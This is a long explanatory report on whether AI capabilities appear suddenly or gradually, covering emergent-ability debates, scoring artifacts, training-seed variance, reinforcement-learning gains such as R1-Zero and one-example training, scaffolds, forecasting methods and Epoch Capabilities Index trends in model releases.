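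Even when a signal comes early, researchers have nearly always found it in hindsight, by studying the finished mechanism and then looking for its beginnings in older checkpoints. A developer watching for an ability that no model has yet would have no finished mechanism to study. Barez and colleagues say these signals must be tested on predictions made in advance before anyone can rely on them.

### From small models to large ones

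The largest model that Baherwani and colleagues studied had 410 million parameters, about a thousandth as many as Llama 3 405B. The skills they tested were also narrow, and they leave open whether their findings apply to larger models or more sophisticated abilities. Fixing a large program, for instance, probably takes many smaller skills. Under the quantization model, such an ability would improve gradually if its component skills arrived at different times, and suddenly if they arrived close together.

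There is less direct evidence from larger models. The survey by Barez and colleagues, which covers work up to 2026, includes some research on the order in which models learn. Features that track individual tokens and surface statistics form before more abstract ones, including some that work across languages.

In one larger experiment, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on text after removing material related to biological hazards. The models didn't acquire the targeted knowledge. This shows that some abilities depend on having the right data, however long training lasts. It doesn't show whether a model that does see the data learns suddenly.

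Reinforcement learning curves are harder to compare with these because training starts from a model that already has many skills. Barez and colleagues say that no published system both monitors a large training run and intervenes when a measure leaves its acceptable range. The pretraining perplexity record that OpenAI published in November 2026 covers more advanced models, but perplexity is an average, so it could fall smoothly even if individual skills arrived in jumps.

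## Comparisons between smaller and larger models

Researchers also look for jumps by giving the same test to finished models of different sizes and plotting their scores against size or training compute. Each point on the graph is a separate model.

### The claim of 2022

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected dozens of cases in which smaller models scored no better than chance and larger ones did much better. It called these abilities emergent and argued that nobody could predict them by extrapolating from smaller models, because those models' scores show no upward trend. The table lists some of the cases, with the smallest model in each family that showed the ability. Gopher is a DeepMind model, and LaMDA and PaLM are Google's.

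| Ability | Model | Parameters | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting three-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2.3 × 10²² |
| Solving maths word problems better by writing out the steps | LaMDA | 68 billion | 1.3 × 10²³ |
| Answering exam questions in 57 subjects (the MMLU test) | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| Answering questions truthfully (TruthfulQA) | Gopher | 280 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ |
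| Telling whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences (Word in Context) | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

When a task shows no improvement as models get larger, experts can misjudge the reason. The largest GPT-3 did no better than chance on Word in Context, and its developers suggested that the model's architecture or training objective might be to blame. PaLM later beat chance by being larger, without the major changes they had proposed.

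The thresholds also depend on how developers train a model. On 14 tasks from BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters beat chance, while larger LaMDA and GPT-3 models trained with more compute did not. Wei and colleagues suggest that PaLM's better data and differences in design may explain this.

### How a scoring rule can create a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these jumps come from how researchers score the answers. Suppose a ten-token answer earns credit only if every token is right. If errors are independent, the chance of earning credit is the per-token accuracy raised to the tenth power.

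| Accuracy per token | Chance that all ten are right | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% | 5 |
| 0.9 | 35% | 1 |
| 0.99 | 90% | 0.1 |

Counting errors by token shows that even the first model gets only half the tokens wrong.

Small tests exaggerate the effect. A model that solves 0.1% of problems has about a 90% chance of scoring zero on a test of 100 questions, which would make it look unable to do the task.

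Schaeffer and colleagues tested four GPT-3 models, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters, on multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit ones. When the researchers required every digit to be right, the ability to produce answers of four or five digits seemed to appear suddenly as model size increased. When they instead counted how many tokens they would have to change to correct each answer, the same outputs improved smoothly with model size. With more test questions, they found that even the smallest model got more answers fully right than chance would predict.

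"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" examined the emergent abilities that researchers had claimed on BIG-Bench. Over 92% appeared under just two scoring rules, one requiring an exact match and the other giving credit only if the model ranked the correct option first. That share is less striking if most of the tests used those rules anyway. But on tasks where LaMDA's performance had seemed to jump, the jump disappeared under the Brier score, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the right answer. The paper also produced jumps deliberately, by giving image models credit only if they classified several images in a row correctly. Models that had improved smoothly then seemed to gain an ability suddenly.

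Chance may also explain some of the jumps. BIG-Bench has at least 220 tasks, about 40 scoring rules and about ten model families, which allows nearly 90,000 combinations. Researchers who search through them all will find some jumps by luck.

The paper's formula also limits how much the scoring rule can explain. It gives per-token accuracy as e^(−x), where x is the model's error on each token, so the chance of getting L tokens right is e^(−Lx). For that chance to rise from 0.1% to 90%, x must fall about 66-fold, whatever the length of the answer. With a longer answer, the rise happens at larger model sizes but is no steeper on the usual logarithmic axis. If x halves whenever the model doubles in size, the rise takes about a 66-fold increase in size. A rise from 1% to 35% takes only a 4.4-fold increase, much less than the gap between GPT-3's two largest versions. The scoring rule can therefore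 easily produce a modest jump between neighbouring models, but a jump from almost nothing to near-perfect performance also requires the error on that task to fall quickly.

### When only a complete answer is useful

For some tasks, the strict rule is the right one. A sum with one wrong digit is wrong, and a program with one wrong symbol may not run. If a user needs all ten tokens to be right, raising the success rate from 0.1% to 90% greatly changes what the model can do for them, even if per-token accuracy improved steadily. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that the best measure may depend on human preferences, which could have thresholds.

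Their argument matters more for early warning. Tracking per-token accuracy can reveal that a useful ability is developing when tracking only complete answers would not. But this works only if researchers already know which task to watch and have correct answers to compare with. Wei and colleagues had found that error on six emergent BIG-Bench tasks fell while scores were still near chance, but they couldn't use this to predict when the scores would rise.

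The dispute has continued partly because people mean different things by emergence. Quanta Magazine reported that other scientists didn't think the scoring argument fully ruled out emergence. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, asks whether an ability still counts as emergent if it jumps under a right-or-wrong score but improves smoothly under a finer one. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) argues that the answer depends on the task and on how a score relates to mastery of it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a more recent overview, still describes the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested.

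### Thresholds in training loss

Some thresholds remain when researchers use finer measures. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models with 300 million to 32 billion parameters on the same mix of English and Chinese text. They compared the models by pretraining loss, the average error in predicting the next token, rather than size.

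Models with the same loss did about equally well on 12 tests, whether they had reached that loss by being larger or by training on more text. On eight of the tests, scores improved steadily as the loss fell. On the other four (two sets of exam questions and two of maths problems), scores stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2 and then began to rise.

Du and colleagues rescored the exam questions using the probability the model gave to the correct option, and the threshold remained at about the same loss. It also remained when they used the Brier score, although that score had already been improving. Lower Brier scores are better, and a model that gives each of four options a probability of 25% scores 0.75. Before the threshold, the models' scores were only falling toward 0.75, which means the models were becoming less confident in wrong answers without getting better at picking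 the right one. A smoothly improving Brier score therefore doesn't always mean that a model is learning the task, which weakens the LaMDA evidence for smooth improvement but not the arithmetic evidence.

Du and colleagues found a threshold followed by a gradual climb, which doesn't support the idea that models go from chance to mastery all at once. The figure of 2.2 applies only to their text and their way of dividing it into tokens. They didn't test very different architectures, and they caution that larger models may not show any new thresholds.

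### Same size, different outcomes

Scaling studies usually train one model at each size, because training many large ones is too expensive. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, used small models so that they could train hundreds, changing only the random seed.

In the main experiment, the researchers trained models to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. The models wrote each answer backwards and had hints marking the position of each digit, which makes it easier to extend addition to longer numbers. The researchers trained 200 models at each size, each with a different seed. At many sizes, some models could add the longer numbers, others mostly failed, and few fell in between.

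Scale mainly made runs more likely to succeed. No model with fewer than three layers did well, nor did any six-layer model with only one attention head per layer. At these minimum sizes, most runs still failed. The share of successful runs and their average score then rose gradually with size.

Suppose a successful run scores 90% and a failed run scores zero:

| Model | Chance of success | Most common score | Average score |
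|---|---|---|---|
| A (smallest) | 10% | 0% | 9% |
| B | 30% | 0% | 27% |
| C | 40% | 0% | 36% |
| D | 60% | 90% | 54% |
| E | 80% | 90% | 72% |
| F (largest) | 90% | 90% | 81% |

The average rises smoothly because it follows the chance of success, even though no single model scores 54%. The most common score jumps between C and D, where success becomes more likely than failure. A researcher who trains one model of each size could, by chance, see the jump at B or at E and might wrongly conclude that no smaller model can do the task.

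Average scores can also hide how models change as they grow. In a simpler counting task, widening the models first lowered their average score, then raised it. The successful models improved with width throughout, but at first fewer models succeeded.

To check whether strict scoring had created the two groups, Zhao and colleagues measured the model's error on the token it predicted worst in each answer. This measure changes continuously, and the two groups still appeared.

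They also ran a version of the experiment on larger models. They took Qwen2.5, an open model from Alibaba, replaced its last attention layer and its output layer with random parameters, and trained it further on news articles mixed with MMLU questions. They did this 80 times with the 500-million-parameter model. When MMLU questions made up 5% of the data, most of the models scored near zero. At 10% they split into two groups, one near zero and the other at or above the 25% expected from guessing. Above 20%, all 80 did at least about as well as guessing. The 1.5-billion-parameter model reliably did at least that well at 10%.

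Most of that split came from whether the model had relearned to reply with one of the four options, so it is weak evidence of differences in knowledge of the exam subjects. Format probably doesn't fully explain MMLU thresholds, though, because the models Du and colleagues trained improved from the start on a reading test with a similar format. Replacing the last layers also keeps most of the original training, so the experiment can't show how much 80 complete pretraining runs would differ.

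A third experiment tested whether models could turn sentences such as "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" into questions. The correct rule moves the main verb's "does" to the front, while a cruder rule moves the first auxiliary, "doesn't". With the same training data, three-layer models scored around 70% on such sentences. Most six-layer models scored 100%, but a few scored zero because they had learned the cruder rule. Even the average score could change abruptly, jumping from near zero to about 80% when the researchers increased the share of sentences that favour the correct rule to 10%.

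Baherwani and colleagues found that larger models acquired skills more reliably in the Pythia runs they studied. They attribute this to larger models learning the necessary attention patterns more easily.

If the same holds at larger scales, some abilities that seem to need a bigger model may only need another training run. If each run has a 30% chance of success, five runs have an 83% chance of at least one success, and a developer with enough chips could train all five at once. But nobody would repeat a frontier pretraining run just to get one skill, and a model that fails at one skill by chance may learn it in post-training.

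### Forecasting an ability before it appears

One way to forecast an ability is to measure very low success rates in small models. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes PassUntil, a 2024 method by Hu and colleagues that can measure arbitrarily small chances of solving a problem. If the models make enough attempts, researchers can track improvement from one model size to the next even while success is very rare. The method fails if small models can't do the task at all, as with the addition models that had too few layers.

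Snell and colleagues, also in 2024, used fine-tuning (further training on examples of the task), which makes an ability appear in smaller models than usual. They measured how far fine-tuning moved the threshold at which the ability appears and fitted a formula to the results. To forecast what a larger model will do without fine-tuning, a researcher has to extend that formula back to the case with no extra examples. The method can reveal abilities that small models lack only because their training text contained few relevant examples. But it requires a set of examples, so researchers can't use it to forecast an ability nobody has thought to test.

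Other researchers fit scaling laws to test scores. Some first predict a model's loss from its compute and then its score from its loss. The results of Du and colleagues show how the second step can fail. They trained 28 of their smaller models on at most 500 billion tokens each, and all 28 stayed close to chance on the four harder tests. Someone with only those models could have predicted a larger model's loss quite well, but would have had no data on how scores change once loss falls below 2.2.

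Ruan and colleagues (2024) fitted their scaling laws to existing models from many families, so they did not have to train new ones. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) reports that scaling laws for test scores have generally been much noisier and less reliable than those for loss. Training models on material similar to a test can make their scores look more predictable, but developers of later models may do more of this, which mixes the effect of compute with that of release date. *Prescriptive Scaling* therefore estimates the highest scores that post-trained models tend to reach with a given amount of pretraining compute, and checks whether that limit holds over time. Forecasters can use the limit to judge what is achievable, but a particular model may score well below it.

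Forecasts for a single model are also limited if success depends on the random seed. If 60% of runs at some size succeed, even a forecaster who knows that figure exactly will mispredict 40% of individual runs.

Monitoring a training run can reduce this uncertainty. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, trained 30 small transformers that differed only in their seeds and predicted when each would develop induction from the appearance of the previous-token head that induction heads rely on. The models developed this head in almost exactly the same order as they developed induction, with a rank correlation of 0.977, where 1 is a perfect match. The median warning was 975 steps, or about 15% of the training run.

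Howe then trained ten models on an artificial language where tracking the previous token was useful for other reasons and induction couldn't develop. The warning sign gave a false alarm in all ten, while a stricter sign that combined several parts of the mechanism gave none. These were real forecasts, since Howe recorded each prediction before producing the data, but they depended on already knowing how induction works.

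### What a threshold in size implies about time

A scaling graph doesn't have time on either axis, and its larger models may not have trained on more text than its smaller ones. Training compute is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. By this rule, the GPT-3 models with 13 billion and 175 billion parameters each trained on about 300 billion tokens, and the PaLM models with 62 billion and 540 billion each trained on nearly 800 billion. In each pair, the larger model used more compute because each token took more computation.

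More training data can sometimes make up for a smaller model. DeepMind's Chinchilla beat chance on MMLU with a quarter of Gopher's parameters and about the same compute, which means it trained on roughly four times as many tokens. On the same chips at the same utilisation, the two runs would take about the same time. Du and colleagues found the same kind of trade-off in a more controlled setting, where models that reached the same loss had similar scores, whatever their size and amount of training text. The threshold for an ability therefore doesn't correspond to any particular length of training.

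Chips matter more for how many days training takes. PaLM's largest run took 64 days. The hypothetical cluster of 100,000 chips could do the same number of operations in about 17 hours. Splitting a model of that size across so many chips would waste much of their speed, but even at a tenth of the assumed utilisation, the run would take about a week.

A large gap between two finished models could also come from slow improvement during a single training run. On the harder tests Du and colleagues used, scores climbed gradually during training once the loss had passed the threshold. The Word in Context graph includes only finished models, so it doesn't show whether PaLM learned to beat chance over a few hours or over several weeks of its 64-day run.

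## Large gains from short training or none

Some systems have improved greatly in hours or days. The most famous case is AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that started from random play, knowing only the rules, and learned board games by playing against itself. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports that AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a champion chess program, after four hours and 300,000 training steps. After further training, it played 100 games against Stockfish, winning 28 and drawing the rest.

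Training times for Go programs fell in the same way. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), the version of AlphaGo that played the champion Lee Sedol trained for several months, and its successor AlphaGo Zero outperformed it after 36 hours of training. AlphaZero took eight hours to do the same.

AlphaZero needed only four hours because DeepMind used 5,000 chips to play the training games and another 64 to update the network. A single chip would have needed more than two years to play the same games. *Reinforcement Learning and Life Cycle Assessment for a Circular Economy* (2025) puts the number of games in the first four hours at about 20 million, which would take a person over 5,000 years at ten games a day. AlphaZero is therefore strong evidence that training can take little wall-clock time, but it gives no reason to think that a system can learn from little experience.

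Chess also suits this kind of training unusually well, because a computer can simulate it perfectly and every game has a clear result. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* contrasts it with self-driving cars, citing a case study by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. Developers of self-driving cars followed a similar path, but it has taken them decades because safety and practical limits slow each round of learning.

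### Rewards for answers a program can check

In mathematics and programming, as in chess, a program can grade the model's work, so no person has to. It can compare a final answer with the correct one, or run code against a set of tests.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), by the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes R1-Zero, a model that learned to reason this way. DeepSeek started from a pretrained model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, and applied reinforcement learning without first showing it worked examples. Its score on AIME 2024, a competition for strong high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Training took 10,400 steps and about 198 hours on 512 Nvidia H800 chips. At $2 per chip-hour, that cost about $202,000.

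For each question, the model wrote 16 answers. An answer earned a reward for being correct and another for keeping the reasoning separate from the final answer. The training program then compared each answer's reward with those of the other 15:

advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are correct, a correct answer gets a reward of 1, and all 16 have the right format. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. The program then makes the tokens in the correct answers more likely and those in the wrong answers less likely. It doesn't identify which reasoning mattered, but over about five million answers, methods that tend to lead to correct answers become more common. R1-Zero began to write longer answers, check its work and try other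 approaches, although nobody had shown it how.

If all 16 answers earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question. The method therefore works only if the model already succeeds sometimes. A model that solves a problem 15.6% of the time has a 93% chance of at least one success in 16 attempts, but the chance falls to 0.16% if it solves the problem only once in 10,000 attempts. A network with random parameters would almost never write a correct solution to a competition problem, so it would learn almost nothing from this training.

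Some of R1-Zero's improvement was sudden. Its score and answer length both jumped at step 8,200, when the developers doubled the maximum answer length to 65,536 tokens. That jump came from the higher limit, so it isn't evidence that the model suddenly learned a skill. The word "wait", often a sign that the model is reconsidering, was almost absent early in training, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became much more common after step 8,000. Other signs of reflection increased gradually.

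Developers rarely say how long their reinforcement learning lasts. DeepSeek's finished model, R1, needed about 80 hours of further training on the same number of chips, while the best run behind Olmo 3.1 went on for three extra weeks. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) report in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* that OpenAI increased its reinforcement learning compute more than tenfold between its reasoning models o1 and o3, and that xAI made a similar increase between Grok 3 and Grok 4. More chips could supply that extra compute without a longer run, unless each attempt involves long waits.

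### Training on one example or a thousand

In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a model on a single mathematics problem. The model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, was small and had already trained heavily on mathematics. Its score on MATH500, a set of 500 problems, rose from 36.0% to 73.6%, as high as when they trained it on 1,209 problems. Its average over six mathematics tests rose from 17.6% to 35.7%.

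Training on a single problem still took a lot of computation. To choose good examples, the researchers first trained the model for 500 steps on all 1,209 problems and ranked the problems by how much its accuracy on each varied during that training. They then had the model attempt the chosen problem 1,024 times at every step, which came to over 1.4 million attempts after 1,400 steps. Careful selection wasn't essential, though, since training on almost any one problem the model could sometimes solve raised its MATH500 score by about 30 points or more.

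A single problem seems unlikely to teach a model much mathematics. One of the best examples asked for a wind speed, and before training on it, the model could already do everything except reliably take the cube root at the end. The reference answer, 12.8, was also slightly wrong, since the correct value is closer to 12.7. The model was solving the problem almost every time before step 100, but its scores on other problems kept improving for well over a thousand steps. Part of the gain came from learning to present answers in the required format, as it also did with training on the full set.

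They also tried rewarding only varied output, whether or not the answers were correct, and this added 27.4 points on MATH500. In a separate 2025 experiment, Rulin Shao and colleagues gave the larger Qwen2.5-Math-7B rewards at random, and its score on the same test rose by about 21 points, compared with about 29 for correct rewards. Random rewards carry no information about mathematics, so the model must already have been able to solve many of the problems it gained. Random rewards did little or nothing for Llama and OLMo models. A large gain on one Qwen model is therefore weak evidence that a training method works in general.

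Later work has extended the one-example result beyond mathematics. *One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) reports that training on one well-chosen mathematics problem also improves performance in physics, chemistry and biology. A problem the researchers designed to combine several subjects worked better than any natural one.

Ordinary fine-tuning can work quickly too. In early 2025, Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues trained a model called s1 on 1,000 problems with written-out solutions, which took 26 minutes on 16 H100s. They started from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which had scored about 27% on AIME 2024, and s1 reached 50%. LIMO got similar results with about 800 examples. But AIME 2024 has only 30 questions, so s1's gain amounts to seven more correct answers. The solutions s1 trained on also came from one of Google's reasoning models, and the 26 minutes don't include the time spent training that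 model.

*Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) reports that small models can gain more from distillation, in this case training on R1's answers, than from reinforcement learning of their own.

### Does short training add abilities or bring them out?

The main objection to these cases is that pretraining had already built the abilities, and the short training only made the model use them more often. Researchers call this elicitation.

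Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* using pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if any of a model's k attempts is correct. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, while pass@k with a large k shows which problems the model can solve at all.

One study compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and problems involving images. The trained versions did better on the first attempt, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about nine points ahead of its trained version at 128 attempts. During one training run, the share of problems solved on the first attempt rose while the share solved within 256 attempts fell.

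A made-up test with two problems shows how both can happen:

| | Chance on problem A | Chance on problem B | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20% | 1% | 10.5% | 96% |
| After reinforcement learning | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

Training made the model much more reliable on A, but it stopped trying the approach that occasionally solved B.

A model with hundreds of attempts might guess a correct number, which could inflate the base models' scores. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to some of the hardest problems. On a set of school-level problems, the base model got 25 very hard ones right at least once, and for 24 of them it produced at least one solution with valid reasoning. Guessing also can't easily explain the programming results, because code has to pass a series of tests.

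Reinforcement learning may change only a small share of a model's decisions. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) ran a small base model alongside a version of it trained by reinforcement learning. The base model wrote the answer, but the trained model chose the next token wherever the two disagreed about which was most likely. These substitutions occurred at about 4% of positions and recovered 90.5% of the trained model's gain on 120 AIME problems.

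The first word had a surprisingly large effect. The trained model nearly always began with "Alright", and forcing the base model to begin the same way raised its accuracy from 10.0% to 13.2%, or 35% of the gain. But the later choices contributed more. Using the base model's own most likely token where the two models disagreed gave an accuracy of only 14.7%, compared with 18.4% for the trained model's choices. Inserting words such as "Wait" by fixed rules didn't reproduce the benefit either.

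These results support elicitation, because the base model wrote 96% of the tokens and could carry out the better plans once it had started on them. They also show that training had taught the model which choice to make at particular points, and that neither general rules nor more confident sampling from the base model could replace this.

### Can longer reinforcement learning add something new?

Yue and colleagues studied fairly short training and suggested that more training or better methods might change the result. Mingjie Liu and colleagues argue that longer training does add abilities. Khatri and colleagues describe the Liu group's method, ProRL, as training a 1.5-billion-parameter model for about 2,000 steps and 16,000 GPU-hours, after which the model used solution strategies beyond those of the base model.

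The disagreement partly reflects which problems each side tested. Cheng, Huang and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics for 200 steps (*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, 2026). On AIME 2024, its pass@1 rose and its pass@1024 fell, as Yue and colleagues would predict. On BoxNet, a reasoning task that the base model rarely solved, pass@1 rose from 3.8% to 9.9% and pass@1024 from 34% to 51%. Adding programming problems to the training data reversed the direction of the change in pass@1024 on a programming test.

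Each model answered each of 240 questions 16 times. The trained model used fewer strategies per question, an average of 2.66 compared with the base model's 3.24. But 12.7% of its answers used a strategy that didn't appear in any of the base model's 16 answers to the same question. Sixteen answers are too few to show that the base model could never have used those strategies.

No finite number of attempts can settle whether training gave a model a new ability or made it more likely to use one it already had. Suppose a base model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts. It has less than a 10% chance of solving it in 1,024 attempts, so researchers will usually conclude that it can't. If training raises its success rate to one in 100, it will almost certainly solve the problem within 1,024 attempts. The ability would look new even though the model had only become more likely to use an existing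 strategy. Cheng and colleagues prove, for a simplified model of reasoning, that changing how likely a model is to use its existing strategies can raise or lower pass@k, the chance of solving a problem at least once in k attempts.

In practice, making a rare ability reliable can matter as much as adding a new one. A correct answer on a base model's hundredth attempt is useful only if someone can tell that it is correct. A test can check code, but a user asking for legal or medical advice usually can't check the answer. Reliability also compounds across steps, as in the earlier example of a ten-part task, so short training that only makes each step more reliable could let a model complete a long task it had never managed before.

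So elicitation explains much of what short training does, especially for the Qwen mathematics models, but the gains are still large. It also suggests that if a base model has no useful strategy for a problem, a few hundred steps of reinforcement learning probably won't supply one. AlphaZero shows that reinforcement learning can build an ability from nothing, but it played millions of games, which even random players sometimes win.

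### Do the gains level off?

Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours studying how performance improves with reinforcement learning compute. They fitted an S-shaped curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the starting score, A is the ceiling, and C is the compute used so far. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steeply the score rises. If B is 2, the model has made 80% of its gain at twice C_mid, 90% at three times and 99% at ten times. In that case, a very long run makes nearly all of its gain early.

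The researchers fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a 7,400-step run on a model with 8 billion parameters, and it correctly predicted the score at 100,000 GPU-hours. They measured performance on mathematics problems held back from the training set. The fitted curve for their best recipe, ScaleRL, levelled off at a success rate of 61%.

That ceiling applies only to one model and one recipe. More precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised an earlier recipe's ceiling from 52% to 61%. Longer answers and larger batches also raised it, though both slowed progress at first. A larger model outperformed the 8-billion-parameter one with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. A developer whose run has levelled off can therefore often get further by changing the recipe or starting again from a better pretrained model.

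Other studies fit a straight line against the logarithm of compute, so that each doubling adds the same number of points. In April 2026, Meta reported gains of this kind for its Muse Spark model on training problems. Cheng and colleagues compared the straight line with an S-shaped curve by fitting both to the first 200 steps of their runs and then training to step 350, almost double the compute. The run on mathematics alone stayed closer to the straight line, but the run that included programming levelled off, and the S-shaped curve predicted its average score better.

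The two formulas look nearly identical over a short range, because the middle of an S-curve is almost straight. No score can exceed 100%, so gains on a fixed set of problems eventually level off, but a developer can keep adding harder problems. The supply of suitable problems may not keep up. In Transformer's article, the head of a company that builds training environments says that a shortage of human experts holds the work back and that rushing it produces "slop".

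### Gains without any training

A model can also do better with the same parameters if it gets more time or better software. AlphaZero played better when it had more time per move. R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024 rose from 77.9% to 86.7% when its developers took the most common of several answers. Muennighoff and colleagues made s1 reason for longer by adding the word "Wait" whenever it was about to stop, which raised its score from 50% to 57%, a gain of two questions.

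More computation doesn't always help. Zhang and colleagues tried power sampling, which repeatedly rewrites parts of an answer to favour text to which the model assigns high probability. On MATH-500, it raised a base model's accuracy from 71.1% to 73.5%. On the harder AIME problems, it didn't consistently improve accuracy, and the share of responses with no final answer rose from 12.2% to 22.4%.

Larger gains can come from a scaffold, software that runs a model repeatedly, gives it tools, and checks or combines its answers. In February 2026, a system built by Johan Land scored 72.9% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of working out the rule behind a few coloured grids and applying it to a new one. The system relied mainly on OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which had scored a little over 50% on its own. Land's system tried each puzzle in several ways and chose among the results, which took more computation per puzzle.

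Land's scaffold added about 20 points with no new training, which shows that a model's score on release day can understate what it can do. But the scaffold suited puzzles that came with examples it could use to test a proposed rule, and it might not help with other work. Scaffolds are still important for newer models. On the successor test, ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra scored very differently under two setups.

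Better software also takes time to build, even though building it requires no model training. Someone had to design Land's system and try out its methods. Once it existed, a user could apply it immediately, and could replace its model with a stronger one.

### What to count as the cost of an ability

Each of these gains looks quick or slow depending on where one starts counting.

| Case | Last stage | Gain | What the last stage built on |
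|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, chess | 4 hours on 5,064 chips | random play to better than Stockfish | the rules of chess and earlier research on learning from self-play |
| R1-Zero | 198 hours on 512 chips | 15.6% to 77.9% on AIME 2024 | a large pretrained model |
| One-example training | up to about 2,000 steps | 36.0% to 73.6% on MATH500 | a model already trained on mathematics, and a 500-step run to rank examples |
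| s1 | 26 minutes on 16 chips | about 27% to 50% on AIME 2024 | a pretrained model and a stronger model's solutions |
| Land's system | no training | just over 50% to 72.9% on ARC-AGI-2 | GPT-5.2 and the work of designing the scaffold |

Khatri and colleagues put R1-Zero's reinforcement learning at 3.75% of its pretraining compute. By that figure, pretraining took about 2.7 million GPU-hours. On the same 512 chips, pretraining would have taken about seven months, compared with eight days for reinforcement learning. At $2 per GPU-hour, pretraining would cost about $5.3 million and reinforcement learning $202,000. Neither cost includes failed experiments or the tests that DeepSeek first ran on a smaller model.

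An estimate of what it takes to build such a system from nothing should include all of its training. Pretraining is necessary with present methods, because a model that never gets an answer right can't learn from a reward for right answers. But the same pretraining also supports programming, translation and everything else the model does, so attributing all of it to each ability would count it many times over.

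The amount of warning before a gain depends only on the work that remains. The day before R1-Zero's training began, the months of pretraining were already over, and a large improvement in mathematics was about eight days away. Anyone who downloads an open base model also starts with pretraining finished. Tests of the unmodified model can miss such an improvement, so evaluators who want to know what it could soon do also have to try fine-tuning it and building scaffolds for it.

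## The record of successive model releases

Outsiders usually see what a model can do only after its developer releases it, so the public record is a series of separate points. Suppose the best score on a test is 20% in March and 60% in September. Those two scores are consistent with a steady gain of about seven points a month, but also with most of the gain appearing during one week in August.

The record is better at ruling out jumps than at confirming them. If the best released model improves in many small steps, no release was far ahead of the one before it. A large gap in capability between releases could reflect a sudden jump, but the company may also have improved its models steadily for months without releasing any.

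### The Epoch Capabilities Index

No single benchmark covers the whole record, because models reach near-maximum scores on benchmarks within a year or two. Epoch AI therefore combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch AI finds that the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards, but warns that its estimates for pre-2023 models are very uncertain.

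A later analysis by Epoch AI fits a straight line that rises by 14 points a year from September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models. Models that don't reason at length before answering improved by 6 points a year. OpenAI's own version of the index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to the Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

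Here are four successive record-holders from Epoch AI's data. The last column converts each gain into time at 14 points a year.

| Model | Release | ECI (90% interval) | Months since the previous record | Gain, in months of average progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 12 September 2024 | 136.6 (133.0–138.0) | – | – |
| o1 | 17 December 2024 | 142.7 (140.9–143.7) | 3.2 | 5.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31 March 2025 | 144.6 (142.6–147.3) | 3.4 | 1.7 |
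| o3 | 16 April 2025 | 147.1 (145.3–148.5) | 0.5 | 2.1 |

The steps are uneven, but none is close to a discontinuity, meaning a jump equal to many years of earlier progress. Even the step to o1 equals only nine months of progress at the slower rate from before April 2024. The intervals are also wide enough that measurement error could explain much of the unevenness.

Comparing only some of the releases can make progress look faster than it was. On an earlier scale, Epoch AI put average frontier progress at 0.6 units a year and noted that GPT-5 was about that far ahead of GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released five months before. OpenAI had already made part of that gain with o3, which it released between the two. Leaving o3 out makes progress look more than twice as fast as the average.

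### Whether a change of slope is a jump

In April 2024, the best score began to rise faster, gradually pulling away from the old trend by about 7 points a year. The lead it built over the first full year would have taken less than 11 months to gain at the old rate, so the change doesn't meet the definition of a discontinuity.

A faster trend still matters because it leaves less time for warning. If a dangerous ability lies 30 points above the best current model, developers would reach it in three years and nine months at 8 points a year, but in two years at 15 points a year. The change in pace would also take time to detect. If a model's score is uncertain by 2.5 points, the new trend would take more than four months to move that far from the old one.

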